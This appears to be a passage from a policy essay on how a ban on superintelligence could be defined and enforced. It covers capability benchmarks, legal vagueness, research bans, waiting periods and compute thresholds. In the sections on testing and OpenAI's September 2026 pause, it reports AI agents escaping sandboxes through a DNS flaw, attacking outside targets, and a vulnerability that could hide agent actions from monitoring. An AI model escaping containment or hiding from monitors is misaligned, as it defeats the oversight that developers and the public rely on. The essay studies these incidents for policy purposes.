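Results on ordinary professional work are weaker. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. A year later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

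Epoch AI then tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

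Part of the explanation is probably that a computer can check a proof. An agent can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that passes, and developers can train models on such problems without paying a human to check the answers. No program can reliably tell an important research finding from a dull one, so the same approach works less well for producing important findings.

### By what margin

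"Far", "greatly", "substantially" and "significantly" have no unit. Chess is one of the few activities in which a margin does. In the Elo rating system, a player who is $d$ points ahead of an opponent should score, on average,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. A law about chess machines could define "significantly outperform" as a lead of 400 points over the world champion, and anyone could check it.

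No such rating exists for running a laboratory or negotiating a contract. Blind comparisons between human and machine work could substitute for one, but the existing tests mostly measure something else. The Remote Labor Index counts results that are at least as good as a professional's, so a model that scored 100% might only be matching professionals. Its score would be strong evidence that it meets the "match or exceed" standard, but no evidence that it meets the "significantly outperform" standard.

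An AI's margin over humans is hard to interpret for a mathematical proof, because a proof is either correct or not. Claude's success on a problem that had been open for 167 years suggests a large lead over human mathematicians, but it's one problem, and Alpöge helped. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". That description works as a warning, but a regulator could not apply it, because nobody can say what being even twice as smart would mean.

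### Which humans

The easiest comparison is with an average adult. Most people could not complete a professional's project in animation or data analysis, so a model that completes one 41.3% of the time is well ahead of them. By this standard, current models already exceed human performance on a very broad range of desk work.

The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI both compare models with professionals, which is a harder standard. Fable 5.2 falls short of it on more than half of the Index's freelance projects and on all of Epoch AI's tasks. Good's definition and Bostrom's first one are harder still to meet, because they compare the machine with the best human in each field. A company's ordinary employees are rarely the best in the world at their work, so a model that cannot meet their standard is further from superintelligence than its score suggests.

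The Statement's "all humans" has two meanings. It could refer to each human taken singly, as Good's "any man" clearly does, or to all of humanity working together. The Riemann hypothesis is a rare case where an AI passed even the second test, since generations of mathematicians had worked on the problem and shared what they learned. (Claude had the benefit of everything they published.)

Humanity as a whole seems the better comparison for the danger that worries the signatories. A machine could be cleverer than every individual and still lose to governments, armies and companies acting together. The Sanders–Casar summary makes roughly this comparison when it refers to a system that could disempower humanity. But no regulator can test a machine against all of humanity, so a usable criterion would probably have to compare machines with individuals or small teams.

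### Which tasks

If a system must outperform humans at all cognitive tasks to count as superintelligent, a single exception disqualifies it. Read literally, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's wording would exclude a system that could run companies and win wars but did worse than children at one kind of visual puzzle. A developer could create such an exception deliberately by leaving one harmless skill untrained. Definitions that say "essentially all" or "virtually all" avoid this problem, but someone then has to decide how many exceptions to allow.

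Whether a machine exceeds humans in "most" domains depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. Suppose a machine beats humans in four of nine domains, one of which is mathematics. That is 44%, so it doesn't exceed humans in most domains. If the tester splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and analysis, and the machine leads in all three, the same machine beats humans in six of eleven domains, or 55%, and meets that part of the definition. Weighting tasks by the wages people earn for them would avoid this problem, but would give no weight to abilities nobody pays for, such as deceiving an inspector.

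Some tasks also matter much more than others. In comments that thezvi collected from signatories, the AI safety advocate Jeffrey Ladish reads the Statement as being about AI that can outthink humans in "all strategic domains", such as persuasion, hacking, research and politics, and not just in mathematics and coding. Under that reading, the Riemann proof is weak evidence that superintelligence is close, and the models' weakness at comic timing or crossword clues would not be reassuring. A list of strategic abilities is shorter and easier to test than a list of all cognitive tasks, though a developer could dispute which abilities belong on it.

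### At what cost and speed

None of these definitions includes money or time, though one of the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book is a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At 100 times human speed, such a system would do 40 hours of work in 24 minutes. Its individual ideas would be no better than a person's, so it might not be "smarter", but it would easily "outperform" any person when time is limited.

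If all 10,000 agents in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes ran for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, about as much as 440 people work in a year. A company that could afford enough computers might reach a superhuman result with individually unremarkable agents.

The cost of running a system affects how dangerous it is more than whether it counts as superintelligence. If a system beats all humans only when each answer costs $10 million, its owner can use it for only a few problems a year. It's still sensible to call it superintelligence, because computing gets cheaper and the same system could be in wide use a few years later. But a regulator would have to set a budget for any test, or a developer could avoid the label by spending too little for the model to show what it can do.

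### One model or thousands of agents

Bostrom's 1998 essay excluded companies and the scientific community from superintelligence, partly because they are not single intellects and partly because they do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book relaxed the definition to include "collective superintelligence", a large group of smaller intellects that together perform far beyond any existing mind or organisation.

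The bills also differ on whether a group of AI systems can count as superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal define an AI "system" as a particular model, program or tool, but their definition of superintelligence refers to "artificial intelligence", meaning the technology in general. It could therefore cover thousands of agents that are superintelligent only as a group. The Sanders–Casar summary refers to "an artificial intelligence system", so a company could argue that it runs 10,000 separate systems, none of which is superintelligent.

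Covering groups of agents also makes it hard to decide who developed the superintelligence. If a customer rents an ordinary model and organises 50,000 copies of it into something superhuman, the model's developer may not know. A rule for that case would have to cover the use of models as well as their training, which goes beyond what most people understand by "development", the word used in the Statement.

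Human involvement makes these results harder to interpret. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the way to the Riemann proof. Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. If a human supplied the decisive idea, the result shows what a person can do with 10,000 AI assistants, which is impressive but does not meet any definition in the table.

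### Which definitions already apply

No system in late 2026 meets Good's definition, either of Bostrom's, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's or the Statement's. The Epoch AI result is enough to show this, because a machine that far surpassed everyone at nearly everything would not fall short of ordinary staff on every task in a research organisation. AI has solved mathematical problems that the best humans had failed to solve, which meets the definitions in part, but all five require much more than one field.

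It is less clear whether today's AI meets the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. AI agents already work without help for days, although the Navier–Stokes agents had one precise goal and the bill refers to "broad objectives". Whether AI matches humans in most domains depends on which humans are meant, since current models probably pass this test against average adults but fail it against professionals. The self-modification test sets a very low bar because it includes the words "potentially" and "could plausibly". Sanders and Casar themselves say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

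Existing AI systems probably already meet the cognitive test in the Sanders–Casar summary. Fable 5.2 can fairly be described as matching human performance across a broad range of tasks, unless "human" means an expert. The sponsors clearly have a more powerful machine in mind, and Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems. But a court would start from the text of the law, and the summary's wording describes existing products better than the machine Good imagined.

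### Super Intelligence as the government's word for AI

In September 2026 the United States government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed the document, as did OpenAI's Brockman.

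The order defines Super Intelligence the same way the existing statute defines AI, as any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans set. This definition includes spam filters. Some experts consider the new term "more aspirational than accurate", according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

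The order has little legal effect. It applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). But the order told Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a legal definition of SI for Congress within 60 days, by 28 November, and to consider whether that definition should replace the statutory definition of AI. No draft appears to have become public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

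In the meantime, usage is inconsistent. Giella found federal web pages that use both terms. One State Department page presents the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only in the term's older meaning, for a frontier model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

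The order changes very little for the two bills, because each defines "artificial superintelligence" for its own purposes and a court would apply that definition regardless of what agencies call AI. The Statement is easier to reinterpret because its one sentence doesn't define the term. Under the federal meaning, a prohibition on developing superintelligence would ban weather forecasting software. No careful reader would take it that way, but pollsters who ask Americans about "superintelligence" can no longer assume that respondents all have the same thing in mind.

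If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout federal law, a later ban that used the statutory term would cover AI in general, and its drafters would need another term for systems beyond human ability. If Kratsios proposed a narrower definition limited to such systems, a ban could use it, but an administration that opposes international limits on AI would then have defined the ban's central term.

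The order also helps opponents of a ban, because in the federal government's vocabulary, declining to build superintelligence now means stopping all AI. When the Statement came out in 2025, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, and thezvi objected that declining to build superintelligence is not the same as stopping all AI.

### Whether the word is too vague to legislate

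Critics of a ban argue that a law cannot forbid something nobody can identify. The objection is strongest when a mistake can lead to prison. American courts strike down criminal laws that don't give fair notice of what is illegal or that allow arbitrary enforcement. The penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, as Reason points out. An engineer would have to judge whether a planned system might match "human cognitive performance" without being told which humans or which tasks.

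The Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Johnson v. United States* shows where such a law would be weakest. The Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined typical offence. It did not generally object to applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to a person's actual conduct. By that reasoning, a ban on possessing superintelligence might survive, because a court could examine the actual system. A ban on developing superintelligence is harder to defend if it depends on a forecast about a machine that does not exist yet. The Sanders–Casar bill also bans systems with any listed characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which covers less capable systems but requires another forecast.

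Supporters of the Statement reply that it expresses a purpose and that lawmakers should work out the criterion. In the exchange that thezvi recounts, the blogger Scott Alexander defended it by arguing that people first establish that many of them share a value, then develop specific plans. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, agreed that it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

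American statutes often state a goal and leave an agency to set the measurable limits. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits that are "requisite to protect the public health", and the agency defines them in units such as parts per million. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2001. A ban on superintelligence could likewise state its aim and have a regulator publish the tests for what counts. Congress would need to grant that power expressly. Since 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so if the law only said "superintelligence", judges would decide what it meant.

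The comparison with clean air is limited because chemists could measure ozone accurately long before anyone agreed on how much was safe, while no one can yet measure superintelligence. Whether capability tests could do so is a separate question. A regulator would have to choose the margin, the humans, the tasks, the budget and the unit, and each choice could shift by years the date at which AI counts as superintelligent. If lawmakers left all five open, they would be letting the regulator decide whether to ban existing products.

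Dean Ball, a careful critic of the Statement, objected specifically to its "until proven safe" element, a narrower complaint than vagueness. He told Alexander that he would have stayed silent if the text had said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Kokotajlo, who assumed the conditions were meant to win over people like Ball. But Ball's distinction makes sense. A plain "never" can remain a statement of values, whereas a prohibition with conditions for lifting it needs someone to decide when they are met, and that person has to know what the prohibition covers.

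thezvi's own reading is that nobody should take an action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause" of superintelligence. This is probably close to what most signatories meant, and it handles clear cases well. A hospital that trains a model to read X-rays is in no danger of breaking the rule, and a laboratory that sets thousands of agents to designing their own successors plainly is. thezvi also argued in October 2025 that people who expect no superintelligence for years should expect the rule to have little effect on AI development during that time. That was a reasonable answer to Krishnan, who doubted that even AGI was coming soon. It reassures fewer people after the autumn of 2026, because the more projects have a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, the more of the industry the rule would stop.

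## Restricting the work that leads to superintelligence

The Statement would forbid a result, but a regulator can only stop work, such as a training run, an experiment or a particular use of a model. A law based on the Statement would therefore have to define which activities or designs count as developing superintelligence. Lawmakers could write that definition narrowly enough to affect only a few projects or broadly enough to halt most AI research.

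### From a forbidden result to a forbidden activity

The argument for restricting earlier work has four steps:

1. Nobody knows whether a training run will produce superintelligence until it has done so.
2. By then, the thing the law forbids already exists.
3. The law therefore has to stop earlier systems or activities.
4. Wherever lawmakers draw that earlier line, it will also stop some work that would never have led to superintelligence.

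Scaling laws are a reason to doubt the first step. These are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate a model's compute to its performance. For pretraining loss the usual form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b},$$

where $C$ is training compute, $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from small runs. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described an accurate forecast of the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A regulator could ask for such a forecast and refuse only the runs that would cross the line.

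But forecasting a model's loss doesn't predict its abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, have nearly equal losses but very different test scores. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

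The first step is still too strong, because rough forecasts of ability are possible, but the argument needs only a weaker version. Suppose forecasters could predict a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a standard error of 5 points and normally distributed errors. To keep the chance of an accidental crossing below 1 in 1,000, a regulator would have to refuse every run with a forecast within about 15 points of the limit. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, or ten months of OpenAI's progress. Better forecasts would shrink the margin but not remove it, and nobody knows which score would correspond to superintelligence.

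The second step looks weaker if developers test as they go. A laboratory could improve a model a little at a time, test it after each change and stop short of the limit, without ever creating superintelligence. OpenAI's proposal for limits that rise over time relies on a similar idea. Step-by-step testing works if abilities grow gradually, the tests detect them and the model does no harm in the meantime.

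The last of these conditions failed in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got out of the test environment, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

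These incidents did little damage, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet. Testing reduces the margin a regulator needs, but the tests become dangerous as models approach the limit. Scher and colleagues add that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive inspection.

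A legislature could also resist the third step by punishing only the result and leaving developers to choose their own precautions, as liability law does with many accidents. Developers know their systems best, and the threat of ruin might keep them well short of that result. But a company that caused a global catastrophe could not pay for the damage, and a developer who thought a catastrophe very unlikely would go ahead anyway. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls liability vital but insufficient and quotes Amodei making much the same point.

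### What the lost work would cost

Few people dispute the fourth step, but critics of a ban think it defeats the argument. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial AI, but they reply that people could keep using existing models and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss.

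The case for a broad restriction depends less on the size of the danger than on how much of it the pause would remove, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so removing the whole risk would justify a pause of up to 13 years. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would justify a pause of about 16 months. Counting future generations would favour a much longer pause.

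### Prohibiting research

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 goes furthest. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap training compute and prohibit research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence" or makes violations harder to detect. The agreement is meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, because such a system could find more efficient training methods that make up for the limits on hardware.

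The research ban exists because a cap on compute becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/81 as much after four years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps that give inspectors little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods.

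Inspectors cannot count ideas as they can chips, so the plan is to monitor researchers. This is more practical since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

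The draft makes exceptions for safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, but it is hard to tell in advance which projects qualify. The Google researchers who published the transformer in 2017 were working mainly on machine translation, which seems to be the kind of application the draft would protect. Their larger model took about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, far too little to need approval under the draft. To restrict this work, an inspector in 2017 would have had to recognise from a translation paper that the method would lead to general-purpose AI.

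Regulators would have to cover most research on new machine-learning methods, including small experiments at universities, to avoid missing an advance as important as the transformer. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea." They expect the restriction to be fairly broad within AI but hope it will do very little damage outside the field. They point out that governments have experience restricting research on nuclear and chemical weapons. However, a useful machine-learning experiment may need only a rented computer, rather than the rare materials that nuclear weapons require.

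### Limiting a combination of properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would restrict a type of system and leave most research unrestricted. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes AGI as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans, and superintelligence goes well beyond that.

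A system with only one or two of the properties can be very useful without being a candidate to replace people. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow. A self-driving car acts independently but only drives. A chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not very autonomous. Aguirre calls powerful systems that lack the full combination "Tool AI", and expects them to deliver much of what people want from AI, including advances in medicine and science.

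Aguirre's plan would regulate systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence rather than simply ban them. Their developers would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm the systems caused, however careful they had been. More limited systems would be exempt from strict liability. The most capable systems would also need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before development and again before deployment. Separately, governments would set hard caps on the compute used to train and run models.

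Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to regulate because it depends partly on the software around a model. If a company sells a model that asks a person to approve each step, a customer can write a short program that clicks "approve" every time, and the same model then works for days on its own. A regulator would have to judge what users could easily turn the model into, as under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. Combined tools are similarly hard to regulate. Aguirre would allow combinations that keep humans in charge, but a planning tool, a coding tool and a research tool might together have all three properties.

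In March 2025 Aguirre could reasonably say that autonomy was lagging. By late 2026, the agents that spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem were highly autonomous, and the underlying models were general enough for most office work. The only property they still clearly lacked was the third, top-level human competence in all areas. Regulators would therefore have to decide how intelligent a system must be, which raises the same questions about people and tasks as the word "superintelligence".

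### Making new models wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed restricting how developers use models for recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a matter of degree. At the mild end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematics on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the extreme end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved or able to follow the process.

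To draw a line between these extremes, Amodei wants a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before anyone could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes the proposal in full and calls it promising (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

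The rule is more practical than a research ban because it applies to a finished model at a known company for a fixed time, so nobody has to predict whether the work would lead to superintelligence. It also leaves the new model available for safety research, which is one purpose of the wait.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. Whenever it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six 14-day waits would then add up to a delay of 84 days, but only if all research stopped during each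 wait.

Research would not stop, because staff could keep using the previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The table compares their results with Lifland's median estimates.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
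|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Each new model triggers another wait, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. The delays are still well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

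Lifland also assumed, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Under the proposed wording, a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the agency counted a gain of five points on some capability index as "significantly greater", a company could make six improvements of four points each and gain 24 points without ever waiting. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. It would also need to decide when training ends, because developers can use an unfinished version while they continue to train it.

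Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and transferred more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research and development continue during the six weeks.

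### OpenAI's suspension of September 2026

OpenAI briefly went further. On 25 September 2026 it announced that it had suspended training and evaluation of its newest models, and inference in which those models used tools. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to 北京商报.

The trigger was an incident on 20 September. An agent was working on an information-retrieval task in a training sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off. After failing to reach a search engine, it exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, to contact a public chatbot outside the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

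Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also attributes the suspension to a research model that gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Associated Press story that KQED ran as *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead emphasises that, hours before the suspension, OpenAI had disclosed a review of incidents from the summer in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The timing may have added to the pressure, but the research model's internet access is the better-supported cause.

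It was the company's second such pause in three months. OpenAI had announced stronger safeguards on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It blocked the DNS route at two separate layers. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after the announcement, but did not disclose this until 23 October. It abandoned the run in which the escape occurred and planned a new one with more alignment measures.

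OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several other vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to Reuters.

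It is also unclear which kinds of "training" the suspension covered. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes what resumed as reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models, so pretraining may have continued throughout. That would make sense for a pause meant to stop escapes, because a model in pretraining only predicts text and has no tools for reaching the internet. But a pause on progress toward superintelligence would leave out a large part of the work if it allowed pretraining to continue.

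### Four borderline cases

Work on chips, ordinary software, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and university projects can contribute to more capable AI, but much of it has other purposes. The table applies each rule's general wording to these cases.

| Work | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Three properties (Aguirre) | Waiting period (Amodei) | OpenAI's suspension |
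|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Doubtful for faster AI chips; encouraged for hardware that monitors use | Allowed with a narrow design tool | The new model probably cannot design chips for future training | Stopped only if it relied on the newest models |
| Ordinary coding help | Allowed with existing models, but not for forbidden research | Allowed under close supervision; doubtful for agents that work alone for days | Allowed for a payroll system, not for training code | Stopped inside OpenAI if the newest models used tools; ChatGPT unaffected |
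| Interpretability research | Needed, but doubtful if findings improve general models | Allowed | Allowed if the aim is safety | Probably allowed without running agents |
| Academic work | New training methods probably stopped, even in small experiments | Allowed unless it builds a system with all three properties | A law would cover academics who used the new model to improve frontier AI; Anthropic's rule covers only Anthropic | Unaffected |

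Interpretability is the hardest field for a research ban to handle because the same finding can make a model safer and show how to build a better one. The designers of H3, a 2022 alternative to the transformer, tested their ideas on tasks drawn partly from interpretability research. Under the draft agreement, a regulator might have to approve the original research and then forbid using it to design new architectures. But banning interpretability would make the pause harder to end, since Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have a years-long record of success.

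Under Anthropic's waiting rule, the treatment of interpretability research depends on its purpose, which is difficult to audit. A team could use the new model to study why an older one makes mistakes, call the project safety research, and end up with a more capable successor. Inspectors would need to see how the company later used the results. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the access that employees have, would help.

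Coding help is difficult to restrict because an engineer may use the same assistant to repair a billing page and a training program. During a waiting period, the company could give its research teams access to only the older model. Checking which model they can access is much easier than checking the purpose of every request. However, general software tools written with the new model could still speed up training later.

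Aguirre's test restricts chip-design programs the least. A program that designs better chips than any human is still narrow, so a rule based on his three properties would not restrict it, although its chips might make the next general-purpose model much cheaper to train. He relies on the separate caps on compute to limit that effect.

### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei opposes extending these restrictions into a full pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

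In his September essay, Amodei also rejects the pause proposed in 2023, because researchers would have had little use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good argument for slowing down in 2026, but it supports stopping almost as well, since researchers could also study today's models during a pause.

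Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants governments to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough. He criticises Amodei for saying so little about an international agreement.

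The two also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies spend on AI research and development. He expects people to contest any judgement about whether a model is safe enough, because risk assessment is in a poor state. A cap would avoid the need to judge each model, but it would also hold back research unrelated to superintelligence.

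Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that is still roughly right, Amodei has reason to fear a long pause by one country, and Lifland has reason to think that a few months of domestic delay cannot solve the problem. If negotiations broke down and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume development, as slowly as they could without losing.

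## Training compute as the criterion

Like Lifland's proposal, most detailed plans for a pause limit computing power instead of asking a regulator to judge how safe each model is. Compute is a rougher guide to danger than a good test of ability would be, but a regulator can know the amount before the model exists.

### How to count training compute

Before a large training run starts, the developer chooses the model's size, the amount of training text and the number of chips, which largely determine the total FLOP. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the thresholds in a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It lists this advance knowledge as a major advantage over tests of ability, because a developer is less likely to cross the line by accident. Outsiders can also check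 the total, because a chip can do only so many operations a second. Inspectors who know how many chips a company has and how long the chips ran can calculate the most training the company could have done.

For a language model, the usual approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. It then does about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

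$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP},$$

which is also the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those $N$ is the number in use.

An inspector who distrusts the developer's figures can start from the chips instead:

$$C = n \, s \, u \, t,$$

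where $n$ is the number of chips, $s$ is the top speed of each, $u$ is the share of that speed they achieve and $t$ is the running time in seconds. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, working with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, do about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second and reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week. If the two calculations disagree, either the developer misreported the run or the chips were also doing something else.

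Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a rule has to specify how to count operations. Scher and colleagues would use the actual number or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Otherwise a developer could do more training under the same limit by changing the number format.

### GPT-4's compute as a limit

If "more powerful" means "trained with more compute", the 2023 letter sets a limit of about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which is based on the likely hardware and training time and which Epoch labels low-precision. The true figure may be slightly higher. The company Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Its weaker predecessor used 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and if Inflection-2.5 used at least as much, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The difference could decide whether ByteDance's Doubao-pro,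 which Epoch puts at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, exceeds the limit.

Estimates for other closed models are worse. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch often infers compute from test scores, and in trials on models with known compute this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4o, so an average error could mean that GPT-4o was trained with less compute than GPT-4. A regulator who chose compute to avoid measuring ability could not use this method, because it relies on test scores.

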